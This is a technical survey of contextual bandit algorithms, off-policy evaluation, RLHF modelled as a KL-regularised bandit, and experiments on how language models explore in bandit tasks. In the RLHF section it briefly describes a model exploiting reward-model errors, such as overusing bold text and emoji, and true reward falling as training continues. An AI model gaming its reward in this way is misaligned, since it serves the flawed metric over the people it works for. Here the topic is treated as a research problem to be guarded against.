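$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_\pi P_t(\pi)\,\hat\ell_t(\pi)^2\right],$$

where $P_t(\pi)$ is the policy's probability and $\hat\ell_t(\pi)$ its estimated loss in round $t$. The first term is the cost of starting with no idea which of the $N$ policies is best, and the second is the cost of noisy estimates. The policies that recommended the chosen action have total probability $p_t(a_t)$, and each has a squared estimate of at most $1/p_t(a_t)^2$. The inner sum is therefore at most $1/p_t(a_t)$. Averaged over the random choice of action, this is at most $\sum_a p_t(a)/p_t(a) = K$, which gives

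$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2} = \sqrt{2KT\ln N} \quad\text{for}\quad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{KT}}.$$

Small propensities are less harmful here than when evaluating "always B" because Exp4 rarely takes the actions that have them. The learner's own random draws make the estimates unbiased, so the bound holds even if an adversary fixes all the rewards in advance.

The rate can't be improved much using this kind of estimate. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$ for a restricted form of feedback that still lets the learner compute Exp4's estimates.

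### Searching without listing every policy

Exp4 is too slow for very large policy classes, such as all decision trees of a given size. Reweighting lets the learner search these classes with existing classification software. The learner turns each record into a complete row of estimated rewards, with $r_t/p_t$ for the action it took and zero for the others. The policy with the highest total on these rows also has the highest inverse-propensity estimate, and finding it is a classification problem.

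Epoch-greedy needs at most one such search per round, but its regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. In 2011 Dudík and others published an algorithm with the optimal regret rate that needed around $T^5$ searches. They nicknamed it the "monster paper" for its complexity. Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues (2014), in *Taming the Monster*, reduced the total to about $\sqrt{KT/\ln N}$ searches, ignoring logarithmic factors. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and a million policies, that is about 38 searches instead of $10^{20}$.

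Their algorithm occasionally computes a small set of policies to draw from. These must have low estimated regret on average, and the inverse probabilities of every policy's actions must stay within a limit like FALCON's, which is looser for policies with higher estimated regret. Inverse probabilities determine the variance of the estimates, so the learner evaluates promising policies more accurately than poor ones.

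Unlike Exp4, the algorithm requires each round to be drawn independently from the same distribution. FALCON assumes realizability, so it can meet similar conditions without computing them. This is why Simchi-Levi and Xu called their paper *Bypassing the Monster*.

### Replaying Yahoo's log

The inverse-propensity formula above evaluates a fixed policy. A learning algorithm is harder to evaluate because its choices depend on the rewards it has already received. Li and colleagues used a replay method for their experiment on Yahoo's front page. The algorithm makes a choice at each event in a log of randomly chosen articles. If its choice matches the article the visitor saw, the algorithm receives the click or non-click and learns from it. Otherwise, the method skips the event.

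If each logged article was chosen uniformly at random from $K$ articles, it matches the algorithm's choice with probability $1/K$, whatever that choice is. The matching events therefore have the same distribution as live traffic, and a simulated run of $T$ rounds uses about $KT$ logged events.

The team tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million events from 1 May 2009 and tested it on the following week's log, from 3 to 9 May. They split the simulated traffic into a "learning" part, where the algorithms explored, and a "deployment" part, where they always chose the article with the highest current estimate. The table shows click rates relative to random choice.

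| Algorithm | Deployment | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy without context | 1.596 | 1.326 |
| Epsilon-greedy with user features | 1.769 | 1.309 |
| LinUCB with the same features | 1.795 | 1.647 |

LinUCB's well-known 12.5% gain is the difference between the first and last rows under deployment. Most of that gain came from using context, since epsilon-greedy gained 10.8% with the same features. The exploration method mattered more on the learning traffic, where LinUCB gained 24% and epsilon-greedy with features gained nothing.

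*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) compared replay's offline estimates with live traffic, using a log of about 40 million events from November 2009. The estimates for a policy closely matched its live click rates, both for individual articles and for whole days. The researchers had to count repeated views of the same article as one visit, because users may tire of a story they keep seeing, which breaks the assumption that rounds are independent.

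About 20 articles were available at any time, so replay discarded about 95% of the log. Replay can also mislead when early luck determines all of an algorithm's later choices. For example, an algorithm might settle permanently on a good or a bad action depending on the first context. Its expected reward is 0.5, but any single replay gives 0 or 1, however long the log.

### Microsoft's Decision Service

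All these methods need accurate logs, which are hard to produce. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a system Microsoft built to handle exploration, logging, learning and deployment together. It records the context, action and propensity when it makes a decision and attaches the reward later. It also waits a fixed time before using any record, so that actions with quick rewards don't look better than those with slow ones.

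The researchers had seen several logging errors in practice. To measure each error's effect, they introduced it into a day of training data from the MSN news site, trained a policy on that data, and compared the policy's estimated performance on the training data and on correct test data. Without errors, the two estimates were within 5% of each other.

| Error | How they simulated it | Discrepancy |
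|---|---|---|
| The chosen action leaks into the features | Added a feature marking the chosen action | 8.7 times |
| The log pairs an action with the wrong propensity | Overrode 10% of the actions | 3.0 times |
| A feature is missing at decision or training time | Removed users' demographic data | 2.4 times |
| Some rewards arrive sooner than others | Moved clicks on two popular articles earlier | 1.3 times |
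| Features change after the decision | Reset 20% of browsing histories | 1.2 times |

Human overrides can make logged propensities wrong. If an editor replaces the system's article with breaking news, a typical log records the editor's article next to the probability of the system's original choice.

On MSN, the service chose articles at random a third of the time. In a live two-week test, it still increased clicks on one section of the homepage by more than 25% compared with the editors' ordering. On another section, with ten times the traffic, the gain was 5.3%.

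An A/B test needs separate traffic for each policy, whereas one randomised log can be used to evaluate many. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that testing a billion policies this way takes as much data as 21 A/B tests. But even an accurate log soon goes out of date. A policy trained on one day of MSN data got 73% of a freshly trained policy's click rate the next day and 46% the day after.

One planned application did not need propensities at first. Microsoft's cloud system waited up to ten minutes for an unresponsive machine to recover, so its logs showed what would have happened with any shorter wait. The team used these logs to estimate that a better policy would reduce wasted time by 19%. Once the system starts using shorter waits, its logs no longer show whether a machine would have recovered given more time, so engineers need randomisation and propensities.

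### Millions of possible actions

A large catalogue brings back the problems of small and zero propensities. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns that estimates can be substantially biased when the old policy covers only a small fraction of the actions. Reward models that fit separate coefficients for each action have too little data on rarely logged actions to solve this. Sharing coefficients between similar actions can help. When the Yahoo team let the algorithms learn from only 1% of the data, LinUCB gained 20% with some coefficients shared between articles and 12% with none.

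For a language model, an action can be an entire reply. When the new policy is also random, the weight on a logged reply is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Each of these is the product of the probabilities of the words in the reply. If the new model makes each word of a 200-word reply 5% more likely, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, so that one reply can dominate the estimate.

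One remedy is to break an action into parts and reward each part separately. In Smith (2026), *Improving the process for large-scale recommender systems*, Haruka Kiyohara describes such a method, developed during an internship at Meta. Large recommender systems first select candidate items using little computation, and then a slower model decides which of them to show. There are about $10^{23}$ ways to pick 10 candidates from 1,000 items, so a log contains almost none of the possible sets.

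Suppose the first stage selects items A, B and C, the second shows A and B, and the user likes only A. Because A was rewarded, the standard training method makes the whole set more likely to be selected, including B and C. Kiyohara's method gives credit only to the items that produced the reward, which makes training less noisy. The method requires feedback on individual items, such as clicks. A thumbs-down on a long reply isn't enough, because it doesn't show which sentence caused it.

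## Is learning from human preferences a contextual bandit?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a language model to give replies that people prefer, and theorists usually model it as a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, and the model's whole reply is a single action. The language model is the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible reply. Unlike in the earlier protocol, people usually compare two replies instead of scoring one, and the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

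*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, learned from human preferences. The developers started from a trained language model and had people rank several of its replies to each prompt. They used the rankings to fit a reward model, which predicts a score for any reply. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model so that its replies scored higher. The people ranking the replies looked only at the current prompt, so a contextual bandit is a natural model.

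### Comparing two replies

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions and finds out only which one won. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, trace the theory of preference learning to 2009 work on dueling bandits. They also explain that comparisons are practical because people find it easier to compare two answers than to give each an absolute score.

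Preference feedback doesn't include a number for either action, so a learner that wants to estimate rewards needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula from 1952:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}.$$

Suppose a long answer to an advice request has a reward of 0.7 and a brief one has 0.4. The difference is 0.3, so the long answer wins a comparison with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.3})$, or about 57%. On this scale, comparisons are much less informative than direct ratings. By the earlier $1/\Delta^2$ rule, it takes about 180 comparisons to tell 57% from an even split, but only about 11 trials of each answer to tell an approval rate of 0.7 from one of 0.4.

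The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the result, so comparisons alone can't show whether the better of two replies is good.

Bradley–Terry also rules out cyclic preferences, which can easily arise when a developer pools the judgements of different people. Suppose a third of users rank three replies in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can produce this pattern. Some researchers therefore estimate the probability for each pair directly and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy gives each reply a third of the time.

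### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Human feedback covers only a tiny fraction of possible replies, so a model trained purely for reward can learn to exploit errors in the reward model. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a model that uses far too much bold text and emoji because the reward model likes them. Developers therefore usually penalise the model for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before preference training. For a single prompt, the objective is

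$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to replies that the reference policy rarely gives. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers use $\eta = 1/\beta$ instead.)

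This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta \log Z$. If we substitute this for the reward in $J(\pi)$, the reference probabilities cancel and we get

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}.$$

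The last sum is the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is zero if $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference policy answers 10% of advice requests at length. The solution multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{0.3/\beta}$:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of long answers | Average reward | Penalty |
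|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10% | 0.430 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% | 0.451 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 403 | 98% | 0.693 | 0.107 |

With the larger $\beta$, the assistant still gives mostly brief answers, even after learning that users prefer long ones, while with the smaller $\beta$ it almost always gives the better answer. In both cases the best policy randomizes between answers, whereas in an ordinary bandit the best policy can always take the best action.

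### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Zhu and colleagues studied the case where developers collect all the comparisons before training the policy. They assumed that rewards are linear in known features and fitted them by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable. The fitted rewards converge to the true ones in directions that the data covers. But in one problem with four actions, a policy that always picks the action with the highest fitted reward has an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best possible, however many comparisons there are.

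The failure comes from actions with little data. Suppose people compared replies A and B a thousand times and A usually won, but they compared C with B only once and C happened to win. Maximum likelihood then puts C's reward as far above B's as the model allows, so a greedy policy always gives C. An online learner would soon correct this overestimate, but a fixed dataset contains no new comparisons involving C.

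Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty, the reverse of LinUCB's bonus. The learner builds a confidence set around its estimate and scores each policy using the reward vector in that set that is worst for that policy. This lowers C's score a lot and A's only a little. On the four-action problem, the shortfall of this "pessimistic" policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the learner must measure its uncertainty about a reply relative to a baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

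Zhu and colleagues see the divergence penalty in InstructGPT as an approximate form of this caution, because it keeps the policy close to replies that the data covers. But a confidence set depends on how little data there is about a reply, while the penalty depends on how rarely the reference policy gives it. The penalty would therefore penalize an unusual reply even if people had compared it thousands of times.

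### Finding replies the reference model rarely gives

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training. A popular way to use them is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the solution formula to give the reward, and uses $\beta \log(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$ as the estimate implied by the language model. The remaining term, $\beta \log Z$, is unknown but is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. In the online version, the model generates two replies, a person or another AI model picks the better one, and the developer retrains the model on all the comparisons so far.

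Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that this can fail even with two actions and no contexts. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the best value of the objective for $\frac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, with constant probability. This is about 134,000 rounds for $\beta = 0.01$ and about 36 billion for $\beta = 0.005$.

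To see why, suppose $\beta = 0.01$ and the reference policy gives an excellent reply once in 270,000 attempts. If its reward is 0.25 higher than the usual reply's, the solution formula multiplies its odds by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, so the best policy would give it almost every time. But the learner samples only two replies per round, so it will typically need more than 100,000 rounds to come across it. A small $\beta$ lets the model move far from the reference policy but doesn't help it find better replies.

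Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO objective, which lowers the probability of replies that the reference policy generated and leaves more for unfamiliar ones. This is a form of optimism, because a policy that gives familiar replies low probability implicitly predicts that better ones exist. XPO also compares a reply from the current policy with one from the reference policy, because drawing both from the current policy can result in too little exploration.

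XPO gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best value after a number of rounds proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the policy class and the range of rewards. $C$ measures how well a single distribution could cover the replies of every policy in the class. With two actions, $C$ is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy gives the better one, so the factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ disappears.

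The bound still grows exponentially with the range of rewards, as do earlier guarantees for the Bradley–Terry model. When one reply is far better than another, it wins nearly every comparison, so the comparisons reveal little about the size of the gap. The better reply wins 99.3% of the time when the reward difference is 5, and 99.8% when it is 6. XPO's optimisation problem is also likely to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks. In a preliminary experiment with a language model, XPO matched DPO variants that lack its exploration bonus, using much less preference data.

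### Logarithmic regret

The XPO bound has the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed that if the reference policy covers the relevant replies well, the penalty makes a $1/\varepsilon$ rate possible for small errors, so that halving the error takes only twice as much data.

The faster rate comes from the penalty. In an ordinary bandit, a small error in the estimated rewards can make the learner switch completely from one action to another. With the penalty, the error shifts the probabilities only slightly, and the resulting loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. For the assistant with $\beta = 0.5$, the loss per advice request is 0.0015 if it overestimates the reward gap between long and brief answers by 0.1, and 0.0066, about four times as much, if it overestimates the gap by 0.2. After $t$ rounds,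 estimates are typically off by about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the loss in that round is about $1/t$. Adding this up over $T$ rounds gives a regret of order $\log T$ on the regularised objective, instead of $\sqrt T$.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to prove the first logarithmic regret bound for online contextual bandits with the penalty, without requiring good coverage from the reference policy. Their learner sees rewards directly and adds an uncertainty bonus to its estimates before applying the solution formula. The regret is of order $d \log(NT)/\beta$, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ measures how often the learner can mispredict the rewards of new actions. For linear rewards, $d$ is roughly the number of features.

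*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on regret for a bandit with $K$ actions and no contexts. With a strong penalty, the best achievable regret lies between orders $K\log T/\beta$ and $K\log^2 T/\beta$, ignoring other logarithmic factors. Once $\beta$ falls below $\sqrt{K/T}$, the penalty hardly matters and the usual $\sqrt{KT}$ rate applies. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this threshold is about 0.014.

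### Why greedy sampling explores

Wu and colleagues found that the learner can get logarithmic regret through greedy sampling, without an uncertainty bonus. It fits a model to its data, treats the model as correct, and draws a reply from the policy that would then be best. An ordinary greedy learner can permanently abandon a good action. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the solution formula gives every reply at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its reference probability, whatever the estimates are, so the learner keeps trying every reply that the reference policy gives.

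*When Greedy Sampling Explores*, by Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), gives a short proof for the case in which the learner sees rewards:

1. The regularised regret in a round is at most $1/\beta$ times an average squared error of the reward estimates. The average is over replies from a policy between the learner's and the best one.
2. Least squares keeps the average squared error on past replies at order $\log(NT)/t$ by round $t$.
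3. The policies that produced the past replies can't differ much from the policy in the first step. For any reply, the ratio of its probabilities under any two policies that fit the solution formula is at most $e^{2/\beta}$. So the error in the first step is at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times the error on past replies.
4. Adding up $1/t$ over all rounds gives about $\log T$.

The resulting regret is of order $\frac{1}{\beta} e^{2/\beta} \log T \log(NT)$. The same rate holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons if one reply comes from the current model and the other from the reference policy. Unlike the bound with a bonus, it doesn't include $d$, but it grows very quickly as the penalty weakens:

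| β | Minimum share of a reply's reference probability | Factor for greedy sampling, $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$ | Factor with a bonus, $1/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 7.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 109 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 110,000 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.9 billion | 10 |

Ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better bound when $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ is smaller than $d$. Over 10,000 rounds, this requires $d$ to exceed about 68 for $\beta = 1$ and about 500 for $\beta = 0.5$. For $\beta = 0.1$, the greedy bound is too large to be useful in practice. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' example of a learner that almost never sees the best reply.

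Small simulations show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues ran both methods for 5,000 rounds on a problem with three contexts and three actions. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, and the method with a bonus did better when the penalty was very weak. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with $\beta = 1$, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus. The two studies used different bonuses and kinds of feedback, so we can't tell from them exactly how weak the penalty must be before a bonus helps.

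The fast rate also holds for penalties other than the KL divergence. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) proved that greedy sampling has regret of at most order $\log^2 T$ with any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. Their preference model allows cycles, but the result requires the available actions to cover every feature direction.

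### Low regularised regret can hide a large loss in reward

All these logarithmic bounds compare the learner with $\pi^*$, which may earn much less reward than always giving the best reply. With $\beta = 0.5$, the assistant's best regularised policy earns 0.451 per advice request, while always answering at length would earn 0.7. A learner that followed $\pi^*$ from the start would have zero regularised regret, yet over 10,000 advice requests it would get about 2,500 fewer approvals than one that always answered at length. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret might not have optimal ordinary regret.

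A smaller $\beta$ reduces this loss. Always giving the best reply $a^\star$ would incur a penalty of $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^\star))$, and $\pi^*$ does at least as well on the objective as that policy, so following $\pi^*$ loses at most this much reward per round. To keep the total loss over $T$ rounds to order $\sqrt T$, the designer needs a $\beta$ of order $1/\sqrt T$. But with $\beta$ that small, the regularised regret can also grow like $\sqrt T$, so the penalty doesn't avoid the square-root limit for ordinary bandits.

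Developers deliberately add the penalty rather than maximise reward alone, largely because they don't trust the reward model and because unrestricted training can damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. The theorems, however, assume that $r$ is the true reward and that the learner's set of models contains it. The bounds therefore show how quickly a learner reaches the target that the developers set, but not whether the chosen $\beta$ makes it a good target.

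### Tokens, conversations and reward models

The bandit model fits best when a person sees one prompt and judges complete replies to it. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many implementations treat the whole reply as one action. Even then, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows $10^{1000}$ possible replies of 200 tokens, so a bound proportional to the number of actions, $K$, is too large to be useful. The theory has to assume that replies share features or that the set of candidate reward functions is limited.

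A language model generates its reply one token at a time, so we can also describe the process as full reinforcement learning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. For a single reply, this doesn't change the objective, because the probability of the reply is the product of its token probabilities and the penalty is the sum of the expected penalties for each token. The difference matters for training, where the algorithm has to assign credit for the final score to individual tokens. Lambert explains that PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, trains an additional model to estimate a value for each token. Simpler methods such as RLOO give every token in a reply the same credit, which is closer to the bandit view.

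Conversations are a more serious problem, because each reply affects what the user writes next. Suppose a request is vague, and an immediate answer would satisfy 60% of users. Only 30% would like being asked a clarifying question, but 90% would be satisfied with the answer that follows it. A learner that judges each reply separately will stop asking questions, even if users care mainly about the final answer.

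Developers could instead have people compare whole conversations, and some of the theory extends to this case. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method works for comparisons of multi-step sequences, and Zhao and colleagues extended their 2025 regret bound to multi-step problems with direct rewards. Xie and colleagues' guarantee covers sequences of tokens because adding a token to a text has a predictable result. A user's next message isn't predictable in this way, and Xie and colleagues believe the DPO objective is unsuitable for such problems unless it is modified.

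The bandit model also assumes that every action gets a real reaction. In the standard pipeline, people compare replies at the start, and a reward model trained on those comparisons then scores the replies in thousands or millions of training batches. The training algorithm can have low regret on the bandit problem defined by the reward model's scores while people like its replies less and less. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and others in which the true reward rose and then fell as training continued.

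The solution formula amplifies the reward model's errors as much as it amplifies true differences in reward. With $\beta = 0.05$, a true advantage of 0.3 multiplied the odds of a long answer by 403. If the reward model overrates a reply by 0.3, that error alone multiplies the reply's odds by the same factor. Collecting new comparisons of the current model's replies can reveal such errors, if the people comparing them can tell which reply is better.

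Training for mathematics and other reasoning tasks often replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. This is closer to the original bandit protocol, because each reply gets its own reward rather than one inferred from comparisons. But Lambert reports that many of these training runs drop the divergence penalty, so the guarantees for greedy sampling don't apply to them.

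## How well do language models explore in bandit problems?

A language model can also be the learner in a bandit problem. A researcher describes the actions in a prompt, adds the rewards so far, and asks the model to choose the next action. Unlike in preference training, where an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the weights stay fixed, so the model can learn only from the text in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

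Bandits suit such tests because the experimenter knows every action's true expected reward. The experimenter can therefore easily calculate regret and compare the model with Thompson sampling and with UCB, the version of LinUCB without contexts. *DORA Explorer* (2026) describes bandits as a minimal "unit test" for exploration.

The experimenter can also find out why a model did badly. If it has tried every action many times and still picks one with a low average reward, it has misread its data. If it dropped the best action after one unlucky result, it may have read the averages correctly but explored too little. These failures are much harder to tell apart in an agent that writes software or searches the web.

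### The 2024 experiments

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. The main problem had five buttons. The best one paid 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others paid 1 with probability 0.4. An easier problem had four buttons and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

They varied the prompt in five ways:

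- The actions were buttons or advertisements.
- The wording was neutral or hinted at the need to explore.
- The history was a raw list of rounds or a summary with each action's count and average.
- The model gave a single choice or a probability for each action.
- The model answered directly or reasoned in writing first.

This makes 32 prompts. Most runs lasted 100 rounds, which was too short for total reward to be a good measure of exploration. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB, although in half of its ten runs it never chose the best button in the last 50 rounds. In other runs it found the best button early and stayed with it.

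The researchers therefore counted two kinds of failure. In a "suffix failure", the model never takes the best action again after some point. In a "uniform-like failure", it keeps choosing all the actions about equally often. When they extended runs with the basic prompt to 500 rounds, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of them and earned much less reward than the standard algorithms.

On the five-button problem, only GPT-4 with the hint, the summary and written reasoning avoided both failures. Over 200 rounds, it had suffix failures in 3% of 40 runs, compared with 12% with the raw list instead of the summary. A greedy algorithm had them in 47% of runs. But this GPT-4 configuration had a slightly lower median reward than the greedy algorithm, which does very well whenever its first trials are lucky.

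All three models are long out of date, but later studies still use these measures of failure.

### Misread averages and missing data

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. To test exploitation, they gave each model a history in which each of five actions had been tried equally often and asked for the best choice, which only required finding the highest average reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, especially when the history was long or the averages were close. GPT-5 mini was right every time. Poor arithmetic therefore explains part of the 2024 result, and newer models have overcome this weakness on problems of this size.

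Other models explored too little even when they could calculate correctly. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given ten buttons and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 6.5 buttons on average and rarely tried a new one after the first ten rounds. When the models did not write out their reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the buttons.

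The researchers then asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and act on the result. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. In those cases it chose that button only 21% of the time, and about 60% of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. When the researchers instead made it try every button once at the start, it nearly matched UCB, so it could use the data well but had not been collecting enough of it.

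The smallest model failed differently, by repeating its own past actions. If one action appeared many times in the prompt, the model chose it again in 96% of cases, even when its rewards were low. The largest model did so in only 14%.

### Comparisons with people

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) also separated collecting evidence from using it. In its game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some of them unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. An ideal player wins 67.8% of games. The human participants and the best language models both won about 61%.

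The researchers separated losses caused by poor sampling from losses caused by poor conclusions by calculating how often an ideal reasoner would have won with the evidence each player had collected. For the eight models tested with both little and extended reasoning, extended reasoning reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but the losses from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model sampled worse than people did.

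Sampling earns no reward in this game, so the game doesn't test whether a model will give up reward to learn something. The ideal strategy is to keep sampling the button that currently looks most likely to be biased, so a player can do badly by spreading its samples too widely. GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose its samples almost independently of the evidence.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) used ordinary bandit problems from psychology. Directed exploration means choosing an action because its value is uncertain. Models that reasoned before answering reached human levels of directed exploration when rewards stayed the same over time, but not when rewards changed.

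### The names of the actions

The names of the actions can affect a language model's choices, unlike those of a standard bandit algorithm. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured this effect in *Semantic Bandits*. Their problem has three actions with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once is enough to find the best. They scaled regret so that 0 means always taking the best action and 1 means always taking the worst. The next table gives results for a task in which the model recommends clothes. UCB's scaled regret is 0.15.

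| Names of the actions | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| "Highest" is the best action | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| "Highest" is the worst action | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| The item that suits the user is best | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| The item that suits the user is worst | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

OLMo took the worst action in every round when that action was named "Highest". Trusting an informative name at first is reasonable, but trying another action once would have revealed the mistake. Gemini mostly matched UCB, and the names misled it badly only when it had to combine them with a description of the user.

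The models also reacted to the sign of the reward. Subtracting 100 from every reward doesn't change UCB's choices, because the differences between rewards stay the same. The language models explored much more when all the rewards were negative, perhaps because a negative number suggests that something better must be available.

A warning that the names might be misleading increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it a lot. Both usually raised regret when the names were helpful. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between 0.01 and 0.90 is too large for that.

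### Learning a task from rewards alone

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, tested language models on contextual bandits with many actions. In one task, the context is a customer's message to a bank and the actions are 77 categories of request. The model picks a category and finds out only whether it was right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2% without any change to its weights.

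Listing all past attempts in the prompt did not work. The model learned well only when the researchers removed the wrong guesses and added randomness, either by making the model's output more random or by including each past success in the prompt with a probability of 10%. The random selection gave the model a different set of examples each time, so it made more varied guesses.

Accuracy hardly improved when the researchers removed or inverted the rewards. Meaningful category names helped but were not essential. With meaningless names, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy still rose from 0.8% to 27.6% on a task with 150 categories.

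In this set-up the model generalises from its successes, while much of the exploration comes from randomness that the researchers added. Discarding the wrong guesses also loses information. The loss is small with 77 categories, because a wrong guess rules out only one of them, but large with two, because a wrong guess reveals the answer.

### When an ordinary algorithm does better

A designer can also turn the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and run a standard bandit algorithm on them. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do We Need LLMs?* that this matched or exceeded the accuracy of language-model bandits at a fraction of the cost.

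They also built a hybrid that asks a language model several times to predict each action's reward. The hybrid then chooses an action as LinUCB does, using the spread of the predictions as the exploration bonus. On simulated film recommendations with a linear reward formula, LinUCB did best. When the reward depended on features of the text, the hybrid had a regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. When another language model assigned the reward, the hybrid's advantage was less clear: its regret was 35.6, compared with 43.2 for LinUCB, with a standard deviation of about 7 for each.

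Harris and Slivkins found a similar limit in contextual problems. In one test, the contexts were descriptions of objects in a room and the rewards did not follow a linear formula. Linear regression still found the best action about 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did worse. Letting a model run code helped on a linear problem, where GPT-4 with code beat GPT-5.2 without it. But it raised the cost of the experiment from a few dollars to about $70, and the running time from five minutes to more than six hours.

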